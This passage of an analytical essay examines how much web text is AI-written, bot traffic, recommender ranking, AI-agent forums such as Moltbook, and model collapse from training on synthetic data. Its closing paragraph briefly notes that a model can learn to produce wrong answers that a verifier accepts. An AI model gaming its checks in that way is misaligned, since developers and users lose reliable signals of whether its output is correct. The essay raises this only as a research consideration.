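The second detector, Binoculars, gives the estimate little support. It measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, so it works quite differently from Open Pangram, which was trained on labelled examples. Binoculars flagged only 8 to 13 per cent of the recent pages that Open Pangram flagged, so the estimate depends mostly on one detector. Pew, Dolezal and colleagues, and Graphite all used detectors from the same company, which makes agreement among the four studies weaker evidence than it looks. The best independent check comes from Graphite's other two detectors, GPTZero and Copyleaks, which showed a similar trend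 in new articles.

People may also have helped write a page that contains AI text. Open Pangram flagged 94 per cent of a set of English essays and scientific texts that people had written with a model. Pangram's detectors flagged at least a quarter of those texts in which the model had supplied less than a quarter of the words. A shop owner who asks a chatbot to tidy up her product descriptions adds to the 24 per cent, although she decided what to say and whether to publish it.

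### Why Pew's figure is so much lower

Bestvater and colleagues at Pew found AI text on 10 per cent of pages, while Visokay and colleagues found it on 24 per cent using the same archive and free detector only a month later. The real gap is wider, because Pew sampled only English pages, and the figure from Visokay and colleagues for English pages is 32.8 per cent.

Pew Research Center didn't correct for detector error, but this explains little of the gap. Pew reports that Open Pangram flagged about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT. With that false-positive rate and a sensitivity of 72 per cent, the correction raises Pew's figure from 10 per cent to about 13 per cent.

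The choice of pages matters more. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removed 42 per cent of the pages in the snapshots. Pew kept such pages in its sample. If a similar share of English pages was removed, and none of them had detectable AI text, including them would lower the 32.8 per cent figure to about 19 per cent.

The two teams also gave the detector different text. Visokay and colleagues first removed menus, footers and other standard elements. Pew used the archive's plain-text version of the whole page, which includes navigation links and copyright notices that probably make a page with AI-written text look more human.

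Visokay and colleagues estimate that Open Pangram would flag 13 to 19 per cent of English pages if they kept the short pages and left the menus in. They write that this range "brackets" Pew's result, but Pew's figure of 10 per cent lies below it, which leaves at least three percentage points unexplained. Part of that gap may come from the cut-off each team used for the detector's score, or from how each decided that a page was in English.

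The higher figure is the more relevant measure of how much of the web's readable prose involves AI, because pages with almost no text provide little evidence of who writes that prose. Pew's figure is closer to what a crawler collects when it saves everything. Both teams found that growth has sped up. In Pew's six-month averages, the share for .com pages was 3.8 per cent in early 2024, 5.5 per cent a year later and 9.4 per cent in early 2026, so the second year's increase was more than twice the first.

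### New pages and all pages

Graphite reports that the share of new articles written by AI has stopped growing. It reached 35.9 per cent one year after ChatGPT's release and 48 per cent after two years, and it has stayed near 50 per cent in every quarter since the start of 2025. Meanwhile, the share of all pages with AI text has risen faster than before.

These findings are compatible. Imagine a web of 1,000 human-written pages that gains 200 pages a year, half of them by AI.

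| Years | All pages | AI pages | AI share of new pages | AI share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | – | 0% |
| 1 | 1,200 | 100 | 50% | 8% |
| 3 | 1,600 | 300 | 50% | 19% |
| 5 | 2,000 | 500 | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 33% |

The share of all pages keeps rising towards 50 per cent because the new pages contain more AI text than the old ones. Each year it moves by

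(new pages ÷ all pages) × (AI share of new pages − AI share of old pages)

In this example the rise slows every year, but on the real web it has accelerated, so a constant 50 per cent can't be the whole explanation. Between January 2025 and August 2026 the AI share of English-only pages grew by 10.8 points a year and averaged roughly 24 per cent. If half of all new pages had AI text, about two-fifths of English pages would have had to be new or rewritten every year (10.8 divided by the 26-point gap between 24 and 50), which would be a very high turnover. AI text may also still be spreading among shop pages, company sites and other pages that Graphite doesn't count as articles, or people may increasingly be using AI to edit pages they mostly wrote themselves.

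Among the July 2026 pages in Pew Research Center's sample, 35 per cent of those dated after ChatGPT's release had AI text, compared with 10 per cent of the whole sample. Only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a date in their code, though, and Pew warns that they are not a random selection. Dolezal and colleagues also found 35 per cent, but the match is partly a coincidence because Pew's figure covers everything dated since November 2022, while theirs covers pages first archived in a single month of 2025.

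Graphite suggests, but hasn't tested, that the share of AI articles levelled off because publishers found that such articles do badly in search results. If it is right, the limit came from the publishers' need for readers, which is a human input. Alternatively, articles written by newer models may be harder to detect, although Graphite's detectors caught nearly all the unedited articles it generated with models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

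If the share of all pages kept growing by 8.1 points a year from 23.6 per cent, it would reach half around November 2029. At the earlier rate of 4.6 points a year, it would take until 2032.

This calculation is not a forecast, because the same straight line would reach 100 per cent in early 2036 and then pass it, so the trend cannot stay linear. The growth rate has already changed once since ChatGPT's release, and it could change again in either direction. If the AI share of new pages stayed at or below 50 per cent, the AI share of all pages could never pass 50 per cent unless people deleted human-written pages faster than AI-written ones.

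### The prediction of 90 per cent by 2026

The best-known forecast on this subject has now reached its target date. It appeared in a 2022 report on deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings and videos) by the Innovation Lab of Europol, the European Union's police agency: "as much as 90% of online content may be synthetically generated by 2026".

Europol took this number from somebody else and did no measurement of its own. It attributed the estimate to "experts", whom the sentence does not name. The blogger Christopher Pierznik, who quoted the estimate that September in *We’re all dinosaurs and the asteroid is already in sight* (Pierznik, 2022), mentions that the report draws on other books and articles.

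The claim became firmer as others repeated it. An article by Maggie Harrison quoted the original wording but changed "may" to "will" in its headline, "90% of Online Content Will Be AI-Generated by 2026". *Navigating the AI content boom* (Sevilla, 2023), an August 2023 note for the market-research firm eMarketer, attributed the figure to "a study by Europol". The newsletter writer Matt Klein published the figure in April 2024 and looked into it after a reader objected. He traced it through his own source, the website Futurism, to Europol's lab and wrote that he had thought the number hyperbolic all along (Klein, 2024). In September 2026, an article from the University of Technology Sydney still included the Europol report in its reference list, next to Graphite's much lower counts (UTS, 2026).

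For text, the outcome is well below 90 per cent. About a quarter of all pages with enough text to test have some AI writing or editing, and about half of new articles are mainly AI-written. Even the loose test in the Ahrefs survey flagged only 74 per cent of new pages.

The original claim covered more than text, however. Europol defined synthetic media as media "generated or manipulated" with AI, which includes pictures, sound and video. Read broadly, the definition could even include a photograph that a phone has sharpened automatically. Studies of text can't show what share of all media is synthetic. The claim is also a poor guide to the future, because its wording, "as much as" and "may", is consistent with almost any outcome.

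### How much of it reaches readers

Page counts don't measure how much attention pages get, but links can be used to estimate it roughly. PageRank can be read as the share of time that someone following links at random would spend on each domain. Averaged over the snapshots that Visokay and colleagues studied, the most central domains had 4 per cent of the pages but would receive 30 per cent of this visitor's time. These domains also have the least AI text, so the visitor would come across it less often than the overall figure of 24 per cent suggests.

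People don't follow links at random, and many reach articles through a search engine or a chatbot. Graphite reports from a separate study that AI-written articles largely do not appear in Google or ChatGPT, despite making up half of what sites publish. It suspects that they also get less traffic than human-written articles but hasn't measured this. Graphite sells companies advice on how to be found in search, so it has some interest in the conclusion that cheap automatic articles don't work. Its claim is also consistent with either people or machines being in control. Ranking programs may be keeping machine-written text away from readers, but they are machines too, and how far people direct them is a separate question.

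Newspapers are a useful comparison because they have editors and regular readers. Jenna Russell and colleagues audited 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in the summer of 2025. According to a summary by Visokay and colleagues, about 9 per cent showed signs of AI use, mostly in small local papers. Graphite estimated that the figure for new online articles that year was around 50 per cent. The two studies used different detectors and definitions, but a gap that large suggests that publishers' decisions about what to print still greatly affect how much AI text their readers see.

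## Finding out who collects, sorts and distributes information

Counting machine-written pages doesn't show whether machines run the whole cycle, because people may still find, rank and share those pages. *Machine Culture* (2023), by Brinkmann and colleagues, divides the cycle into variation, transmission (much like Blackmore's copying) and selection. As *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) summarizes it, machines now take part in all three. Some programs produce and pass on new variants, while recommender systems choose what to show each user and so change what people learn from one another.

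Machines can take part in each step to different degrees, so it matters whether a person decides, a machine carries out a choice a person made earlier, or a machine decides alone. The usual example of machine variation is "Move 37", a move in the board game Go by the program AlphaGo, which estimated the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. The move came out of games AlphaGo had played against itself, but human players then decided whether to copy it. *Technohybridism* (2026), on how AI changes language, likewise describes machine-generated variation as "subject to human and institutional selection".

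### Collecting

Most automatic collection carries out choices people made earlier. An engineer decided what an electricity meter would measure and how often, so nobody has to decide on each reading. Developers specify less of what a web crawler collects. They give it starting addresses and rules for following links, and it then reaches millions of pages they have never heard of.

Web traffic is the usual evidence for how much of this goes on. In these counts, a bot is any program that sends requests to websites, including search crawlers, price scrapers, services that check whether a site is still up, programs that try out stolen passwords, and crawlers that gather training data. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) puts automated traffic at more than 53 per cent of all web traffic in 2025, up from 51 per cent in 2024. According to Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic*,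 which covers the same research, malicious bots account for 40 of those 53 points, and search engines, AI agents and all other automated visitors account for the other 13.

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of websites, gives a similar figure for a narrower measure. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, posted on 3 June 2026 that bots made 57.4 per cent of requests for HTML, the files that contain the text of web pages. The marketing news site PPC Land reported that bots had overtaken people that month, more than a year before Prince had expected. But PPC Land had earlier reported Cloudflare's averages for 2025 as 43.5 per cent for people and 56.6 per cent for bots, made up of 47.9 per cent for non-AI bots, 4.5 per cent for Google's main crawler and 4.2 per cent for AI bots. If Cloudflare used the same definitions both times, bots were already ahead in 2025 and their share has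 barely changed.

Bots make up much less of the total when the count includes every kind of file. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), a compilation of Cloudflare data, gives 35.5 per cent of all web requests for July to September 2026, up from 30.1 per cent a year earlier. Bots' share is probably lower by this count because browsers also request a page's images and scripts. For a page with 30 of these, a person's browser sends 31 requests, while a crawler that collects only text sends one, for the HTML. If each visits once, the crawler makes half of the HTML requests but only 3 per cent of all requests.

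Imperva and Cloudflare both sell protection against bots, so both benefit if website owners worry about them. Cloudflare draws its figures from its customers' traffic. The *2026 Bad Bot Report* (2026), the edition of the Imperva study from its parent company, Thales, draws on teams that investigate and block bot attacks. Sites that buy such protection may attract more bots than other sites do. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* reports that a third security company, HUMAN Security, found that automated traffic grew by more than 23 per cent in 2025 and human traffic by about 3 per cent. Both HUMAN's and Imperva's figures show bot traffic growing faster than human traffic, but HUMAN's imply that the ratio of bots to people rose by about 19 per cent, while Imperva's shift from 51 to 53 per cent of traffic implies a rise of about 8 per cent.

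These traffic counts don't measure how much is read. Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* compares the number of pages that AI companies' crawlers fetch with the number of visitors those companies send back. In July 2025 Anthropic fetched 38,000 pages for each visitor it referred, and Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, fetched 194. A site's log shows one request whether the developer discards the page straight after collecting it or uses it to train a model that answers millions of people. The HTML count also leaves out streaming, mobile apps, games and email, as VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data* points out.

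A bot's request for a page does not show that a machine decided to make it. Cloudflare's *2025 Year in Review* counts "user action" crawlers as AI bots, but these fetch a page because somebody has just asked a chatbot a question. Training crawlers follow a company's standing instructions, and they made up 68 per cent of AI-driven traffic in HUMAN Security's data. Agents, which have the most freedom to decide what to look for next, were still a tiny part of the total.

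### Ranking by clicks and viewing time

Recommender systems differ in detail, but a typical one fills a feed in five steps.

1. It picks a few hundred candidates out of millions, such as posts from accounts the user follows and videos that people with similar histories watched.
2. For each candidate, a model trained on past behaviour predicts what the user would do: click, keep watching, share it or hide it.
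3. A formula combines the predictions into one score, and the system sorts the candidates by score.
4. Further rules remove duplicates, insert advertisements and push down material that the company doesn't want to spread.
5. The system records what the user does, and the company uses the records to train the next version of the model in step 2.

Suppose an item's score is its chance of a click plus a weight, w, times its expected minutes of viewing. A gossip clip has a 30 per cent chance of a click, and those who click watch for an average of 100 seconds, so its expected viewing time is half a minute. A documentary has a 10 per cent chance, but those who click watch for an average of 20 minutes, so its expected viewing time is two minutes.

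| Weight on viewing time (w) | Gossip clip | Documentary | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35 | 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30 | Gossip clip |
| 0.2 | 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40 | 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.50 | Documentary |

The user's tastes and the model's predictions are the same in both rows. The order changes because someone at the company changed one number.

Clicks also depend partly on where the system places items. If 180 users see the top item, 90 scroll down to the second, and a tenth of those who see each item click on it, the top item gets 18 clicks and the second gets 9, although they are equally attractive. A system that only counted clicks would keep the first item on top, where it would gain still more. Engineers can correct for this, for instance by shuffling the order for some users or by dividing clicks by views.

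A study of AI agents provides an unusually clean measurement of the effect of visibility. In mid-2026, thousands of agents taking a timed test left notes for one another on a small public wiki without being asked to. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) examined how they chose where to write. The wiki had no index, only a list of recent edits with the newest at the top. Among pages with similar numbers of writers, a page that filled ten of the 100 most recent lines was about eight times as likely to be chosen as a page that filled one. Among equally visible pages, those with a few writers were chosen more often than those with hardly any, but additional writers beyond that made no difference. The list in effect ranked pages by recency, with no estimate of quality, and still had a large effect on where agents wrote. People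 may respond less strongly, since they can remember a page they liked last month and these agents could not.

*The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) says that recommender algorithms "select content for us" and take filtering out of people's control. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that people also choose among algorithms, and so shape how machines behave. Both descriptions are accurate because they concern different choices. The user picks from the ten items on the screen and can leave for another service. The system picked those ten from millions, using a formula the company wrote. A click selects one of the items on display, but the company decides how much it influences which other items are shown.

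If people stopped clicking, the system could keep ranking for a while using old records. But it could not learn who liked a new song, and its predictions would become less accurate as tastes changed. Nobody chooses each item in a feed, but the ranking, like a spam filter, still depends on new records of what people do.

### Summaries above the search results

AI summaries in search add another layer of selection. The search engine retrieves pages that match the query, then a language model uses passages from some of them to write a short answer, which appears above the usual results with a few links. The system has then already chosen among and merged sources that the reader would otherwise have chosen from a list of titles, and the merged answer may leave out a disagreement between them. The reader can still follow the links or reject the answer, but many questions will already seem settled.

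This also changes the signal that ranking depends on. A reader who stops at the summary doesn't visit the sites it draws on and gives the search engine no click to learn from. Cloudflare reports that Google's referrals to news sites were about 9 per cent lower in March 2025 than in January. Summaries replacing visits could explain the fall, but so could a quieter month for news or a change in Google's ranking. To isolate the effect of summaries, a researcher would have to randomly assign users to see the same results with or without a summary and compare what they opened.

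Graphite observed that AI-written articles rarely appear in Google or ChatGPT, which fits the same division of labour. If ranking keeps them out, a program rejects each article, but it applies a standard that the search company's staff chose and can revise.

### Moltbook as a test of distribution

Many automated accounts distribute information without any independence, such as one that posts each new earthquake reading from a public sensor. Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, is a better test because agents were supposed to do all the posting, reading, voting and replying there.

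Moltbook's headline number was 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone, and its *Hacking Moltbook* counts 17,000 people behind those agents, or about 88 agents per person. Gal Nagli of Wiz wrote that the site could not tell whether an agent was AI or "just a human with a script" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) followed the forum from its launch on 27 January to 6 October 2026 and found that only about 185,000 agents, some 12 per cent of those registered, had ever posted or commented.

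Some agents were independent in the sense that they could post for weeks without a prompt from their owners. But *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the text files owners used to set an agent's beliefs, personality, posting rules and memory. Regular posting is therefore weak evidence of independence, since an owner may have chosen both the subject and the timetable. Some owners wrote tight instructions and others left a lot open, so the files don't show how much any one agent decided for itself.

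This affects how to read Li's estimate that 15.3 per cent of the accounts with enough posts looked autonomous. Li tested the timing method against the forum's 44-hour shutdown, but gives two conflicting explanations of the result. In one passage, Li says accounts with irregular timing made up 87.7 per cent of those posting in the first six hours after the restart because agents on timers had to wait for their owners to log them in again. In another, Li says 47.9 per cent of the accounts active from 3 to 6 February looked autonomous because agents on timers needed no manual reconfiguration. Both percentages could be right, since they cover different periods, but the explanations contradict each other, so the shutdown supports the 15.3 per cent figure less firmly than Li claims.

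The agents answered posts but seldom built on one another's answers, both in the first week, which Eziz studied, and over eight months. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that in discussions with at least 25 comments, the longest chain of replies had a median length of three. If each comment led to one further comment on average (an R of 1), chains would lengthen with the square root of the number of comments, so a discussion four times as large would be about twice as deep. On Moltbook, such a discussion was only about 15 per cent deeper. The analysis leaves out threads of 100 comments or more, which are 0.5 per cent of posts but hold about 62 per cent of comments.

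When one agent commented on another's post, the second also rarely commented on any of the first agent's posts. Li reports that this happened in about 1 per cent of cases, compared with 20 to 30 per cent in typical human networks. About 86 per cent of first contacts took place on posts with fewer than ten upvotes, which Li takes as a sign that agents replied to whatever was new in the feed. Direct mentions accounted for under 1 per cent of first contacts. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) leaves open whether the forum is a "thin simulacrum" of human behaviour online or agents have a social life that doesn't resemble conversation.

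Voting did little to weed out bad posts. De Marzo and colleagues checked a sample with 13.5 million votes and found that 0.31 per cent were downvotes. Upvotes were still extremely concentrated, and *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top tenth of posts received 96.64 per cent of them. The forum's instructions partly influenced what agents upvoted, by suggesting subjects such as something an agent had helped its human with. In Li's data, posts that followed these suggestions averaged 38 upvotes, compared with 8 for other posts.

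Activity lasted, but at a much lower level. The number of agents active in a week peaked near 124,000 soon after the launch, then fell more than tenfold. In early October 2026 the forum still had roughly 10,000 new posts a day, but only a few dozen new agents were joining daily. Meta had announced in March that it was buying the site, according to Associated Press' *Meta to acquire Moltbook, the social network for AI agents* (2026). The agents' software, OpenClaw, runs on the owners' own machines, so the steady posting shows that thousands of owners left it switched on, not that the forum could run without them. Much of the early volume was also junk. De Marzo and colleagues excluded 33,578 posts that spam bots had flooded, which held about half of all the comments in their data.

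### Where the variety comes from

Moltbook also gives some evidence on variation, which looks like the part of the cycle that language models do best. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) represented each post's meaning as a list of numbers and measured how far apart posts were. Identical texts score 0, and unrelated posts by two users of Reddit, the human forum that Moltbook imitates, score about 0.89. In an average week, one Reddit user's posts were 0.79 apart, while one agent's were 0.49 apart. The agents' figure also fell by 0.013 a week over their first four weeks, while the Reddit users' did not. That decline is small compared with the gap between agents and Reddit users, and for most individual agents it was too small to distinguish from chance.

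About one agent in eight stayed varied and also distinct from its peers. Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53 to find out why. One owner had set his agent to write about food affordability, noticed that it was "always responding to the same stuff", and widened its brief to finance. Another had long conversations with his agent about books that had influenced him. In the survey, owners of more and less varied agents had changed their agents' setup about equally often. Among those who had made a change, however, 39 per cent of owners with more varied agents had most recently altered the model settings, tools or sources of information, compared with 6 per cent of owners with less varied agents.

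The samples are small, and the comparison can't show that the owners caused the variety, because an owner who wants surprising posts may also pay for a better model. Still, a reader of the forum would have credited the agent with the switch to finance, which was its owner's decision.

### Copying without choosing

The wiki is a stronger case of machines acting alone, because no owner had asked for the notes or set a style for them. Each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards, so anything one group of agents passed to the next went through the pages. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia studied where the agents wrote, the names they gave themselves and their wording. The 1,201 usernames of agents that worked on the test questions contain 4,128 pieces, such as "Scout" or "Helper", but only 256 different ones. A simple model reproduces how common each piece was. In the model, every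 newcomer builds a name from three pieces, with a 7 per cent chance of inventing each piece and otherwise copying it from one of the last thirty names. The agents copied wording in a similar way. When the form on the page in front of an agent differed from the most recent uses elsewhere, the agent chose the page's form 72 per cent of the time.

Variation and transmission both continued for weeks without a person deciding what to write or what to copy. It is less clear whether selection did. The copying model has no term for quality. In the model, a name becomes common because it was in view when the next agent arrived. Biologists call this drift, and it can make one variant dominant without making anything better. Blackmore's argument relies on better variants tending to survive, so drift alone is not enough to support it.

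Drift may be all we should expect for usernames and punctuation, where one choice is about as good as another. De Marzo and colleagues did not test whether agents copied right answers more often than wrong ones. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) comes closer, because agents in its laboratory study earned a payoff for good guesses in a shared search. The language-model agents copied one another more than human participants did, but the correlation between how much an agent copied and how well it did was only 0.25, compared with 0.87 to 0.90 for two standard mathematical search strategies. Programs can evidently copy what works when their designers build in a measure of success, but the language-model agents mostly failed to use such a measure.

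On the wiki, a human moderator made the strictest selection, eventually deleting almost everything the agents had written, typically about fifteen days after they created a page.

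## Testing whether machine-made information can replace human input

Text passed from one agent to the next can drift without becoming more accurate, as the wiki's usernames did. The same could happen on a larger scale when developers train new models on older models' output. Whether machine-made information could sustain itself depends partly on whether it stays accurate and varied once people stop adding to it.

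Synthetic data is training material that a model produced, rather than material people wrote or instruments measured. Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy that occurs when successive generations of models train on earlier models' output.

### Model collapse in its simplest form

Suppose the heights of adults in a town follow a normal distribution (the bell-shaped curve) with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. The variance, the square of the standard deviation, is 100. A researcher measures 100 people, fits a normal curve to their heights and throws the measurements away. She then draws 100 imaginary heights from the fitted curve, fits a new curve to those, and repeats.

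The usual way to fit the curve is maximum likelihood, which picks the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. Its variance is the average squared distance of the heights from their own mean. On average this comes out slightly too small, because the sample's mean lies closer to the sample than the true mean does. With n heights, the estimate is too small by a factor of 1 − 1/n, and this happens again in every round:

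expected variance after k rounds = true variance × (1 − 1/n)^k

With 100 heights a round, about 37 per cent of the variance (0.99^100) is left after 100 rounds, which gives a standard deviation of about 6 cm. If the mean hasn't moved, the share of people over two metres tall has fallen from one in 740 to less than one in two million, so rare cases disappear long before the average looks wrong.

Larger samples slow the loss but don't stop it. With n heights a round, the share of the variance left after n rounds is on average (1 − 1/n)^n, which is about 37 per cent for any large n. So with 1,000 heights a round, the variance takes about 1,000 rounds to fall that far.

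Correcting the bias doesn't stop the shrinkage either. If the researcher divides by n − 1 instead of n, the expected variance stays at 100, but that average combines many runs in which the variance shrinks with a few in which it grows a lot. With 100 heights, the median run still has only about 36 per cent of its variance after 100 rounds. (Under maximum likelihood the median is about 13 per cent, so a typical run loses more variance than the 37 per cent average suggests.) This happens because a finite sample always loses some information, and nothing in the loop can restore it.

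The same thing happens to words. A word that makes up 1 per cent of a text has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in 100 random draws, and if it doesn't appear, the next model is not trained on it. In the long run, the word has a 99 per cent chance of disappearing and a 1 per cent chance of becoming the only word left.

### The experiment that made the worry known

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, brought the problem to wide attention. It proves that when a normal distribution is repeatedly refitted to its own samples with the corrected variance estimator, its variance goes to zero with probability 1. The researchers also tested a language model.

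The researchers took OPT-125m, a small Meta model with 125 million parameters, and trained it further on a set of Wikipedia articles. They then gave it every block of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the set and had it write the next 64. They trained the next model on this artificial set, which was as large as the original, and repeated the process for nine generations. They scored each model on real articles by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

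Training on the real articles had reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations were trained without those articles, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. The ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. The researchers suspected that repeated phrases were the cause, but when they penalised repetition, perplexity doubled. When they mixed a random 10 per cent of the original data into each generation's training, performance fell only slightly.

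The result for models that kept no original data is real, but the test conditions were severe. The models also generated their text by beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so favours common phrasing from the start.

### Adding to the old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that data on the web accumulate. New pages join the old ones, and developers can keep what they collected earlier. The researchers compared two ways of using each round's synthetic data, replacing the previous data with it or adding it to everything collected so far.

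Their mathematical case is a linear model, which predicts an output as a weighted sum of d inputs. The first model learns from T real data points that contain random noise with variance σ². It then generates T new outputs with fresh noise, the next model learns from those, and so on. If T is at least d + 2 and the inputs are independent of one another and equally variable, the expected error of the first model is

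E = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

After n rounds, the error is

with replacement: E × n

with accumulation: E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which is always less than E × π²/6

Under replacement, each round adds new noise to the noise from all earlier rounds. If the data accumulate instead, round i's data make up only 1/i of the pool when they are added, so their noise has 1/i of the effect. Their contribution to the squared error is therefore scaled by 1/i², and the sum of these factors stays below 1.65 no matter how many rounds there are.

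Gerstgrasser and colleagues also describe an intermediate case where each round discards the old data but generates a larger synthetic set, of size T × i in round i. The terms are then 1/i, and their sum grows slowly but without limit.

| Rounds | Error with replacement | Error with replacement by a growing set | Error with accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
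| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

(The errors are multiples of E.)

Experiments with small language models, of 9 to 125 million parameters, showed the same pattern. Error on held-out text rose every round when new data replaced the old, and rose faster when the models sampled less randomly, but it stayed level or fell when the data accumulated. A model that generates the shapes of molecules behaved similarly over eight rounds. With a model that generates faces, error still rose slowly when the data accumulated, and the faces lost details such as glasses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment, on a much smaller set of images, in which quality fell quickly even though the data accumulated.

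*Context Collapse* (2026) strengthened the mathematical result for linear models. It proves that, with probability 1 and not only on average, error diverges under replacement and accumulation avoids collapse. It also allows the inputs to change from round to round.

### What accumulation assumes about human data

The bound holds because all the original data stay in the pool unaltered, even though they make up only 1 per cent of it after 100 rounds. The growing synthetic sets in the table show that more synthetic data cannot make up for the loss of the original data. After 100 rounds, such a set is as large as the accumulated pool but contains no original data, and its error is three times as high.

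The bound also doesn't show that synthetic data are useful. In the linear model, a developer who trained only on the original data would keep an error of E, while one who added 99 rounds of machine output would have an error of 1.63 E. Accumulation limits the harm from machine output, but it adds no information that wasn't in the original data.

The truth must also stay the same, as the correct weights do in the linear model and the distribution of heights does in the town. If people in the town grew taller over time, a pool with no new measurements would still describe the old population with bounded error, but it would describe the new one less and less accurately.

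However, the mathematics does not require the original data to be human. The "real" text in the language experiments was a collection of simple children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written, and it could serve as real data because it came from outside the loop.

### Adding a little new human data

The web is less extreme than any of these cases, because people still write. But their text is mixed with machine text, and detectors can't reliably separate the two. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) worked out what happens when a normal distribution is fitted to such a mixture with no labels to show which samples are real.

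Their first result sets a lower limit on the variance in the height example. If the researcher starts with 100 real heights and keeps every height, real or imaginary, in one growing pool, the expected variance never falls below 98 per cent of the true value, even if all the later heights are imaginary. When each round's heights replaced the previous ones, it fell to 37 per cent after 100 rounds.

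They then find that the fitted curve converges to the true one if, and only if, a particular sum grows without limit. Each round adds to this sum the fraction of the new batch that is real data, multiplied by the batch's share of the whole pool. With batches of equal size, a batch's share of the pool falls roughly as 1/t, where t is the number of rounds, and the sum of 1/t grows without limit. So any fixed share of real data is enough, however small. The real share can even shrink towards zero, provided it does so as slowly as 1/log t. But if it shrinks by 5 per cent every round, the sum stays finite and the curve settles slightly away from the true one.

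If less than half of each batch is machine-made, learning is about as fast as with real data only. Above half, it slows sharply. Working through Turgeman and Tirer's model with equal batches shows that the squared error of the mean falls as t^(−2(1 − α)), where α is the machine-made share, for α above a half. At a share of 90 per cent, cutting the squared error to a tenth takes about 100,000 times as many rounds, compared with ten times as many for purely real data. Turgeman and Tirer conclude that detecting and removing synthetic data is still worthwhile, although collapse is avoidable without doing so.

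By Graphite's count, about half of new English articles are mainly AI-written, which would put them right at this threshold. But a language model is far more complicated than a bell curve, so we can't assume that its threshold is also one half.

### Which case fits real training

The growth of training sets looks more like accumulation than replacement. Gerstgrasser and colleagues point to Meta's Llama models, whose training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens to 2 trillion and then 15 trillion over three versions. Common Crawl's snapshots from before ChatGPT also still exist, so developers can return to text that is almost entirely human. Models have improved a great deal while the AI share of the web has risen, which would be surprising if replacement were the right description. This improvement isn't a clean test of accumulation, because developers changed many other things over the same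 years.

Some researchers remain much more pessimistic. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), a survey, concludes that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse and that recovery is then nearly impossible. Part of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found at least four meanings in the literature and use the term for error that grows without limit. Turgeman and Tirer also apply it to a model that settles permanently on a slightly wrong answer. A small share of synthetic data can easily do some lasting damage without making a model useless.

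But the reassuring results leave gaps, because most of them describe one model learning from a single pool of data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) considers several models that learn from one another. In one example, three models train on each other's output, and a fourth trains on natural data plus the output of one of the three. The fourth can inherit their problems even if natural data make up a large part of its training set. This example is closer than the single-model case to an industry in which companies train models on text from their competitors' chatbots.

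Selection can also go wrong before training starts. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) studies systems that first choose which variables to use and then fit a model to them. If synthetic data lead the first step to discard a variable that matters, keeping all the old data doesn't help the second step, which no longer includes that variable. Web text filters could cause a similar problem by discarding unusual human writing as junk, which would remove the rare cases that collapse would also remove.

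Developers also rarely feed a model's raw output back into training. Instead, they commonly have a model rephrase human-written pages as, for example, clear encyclopaedic prose or questions and answers. Kang and colleagues at Meta tested this in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on ordinary web text. A mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds ordinary text reached the same error five to ten times faster when the data budget was large. Rephrasing makes better use of human-written pages, but it still needs them as source material.

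### How a verifier adds information

A loop can improve on what it started with if a check outside the model separates good output from bad. Such a check, called a verifier, might be a proof checker, a program test or an experiment.

Suppose a model solves one problem in ten. If a developer trained the next model on all its answers, nine in ten examples would be wrong. If a perfect verifier first rejected the wrong answers, every remaining example would be right, and the next model could learn from solutions that its predecessor reached only occasionally. The verifier's verdicts add information that the model could not have supplied reliably itself.

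Real verifiers make mistakes, and these matter most on hard problems. In the table, the verifier accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones.

| Answers that are correct | Wrong answers the verifier lets through | Wrong answers among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 31% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |

A verifier that is good enough for easy problems can therefore be nearly useless for hard ones. If a model learns to produce wrong answers that the verifier accepts, the error rate will rise during training and the results will be worse than those in the table.

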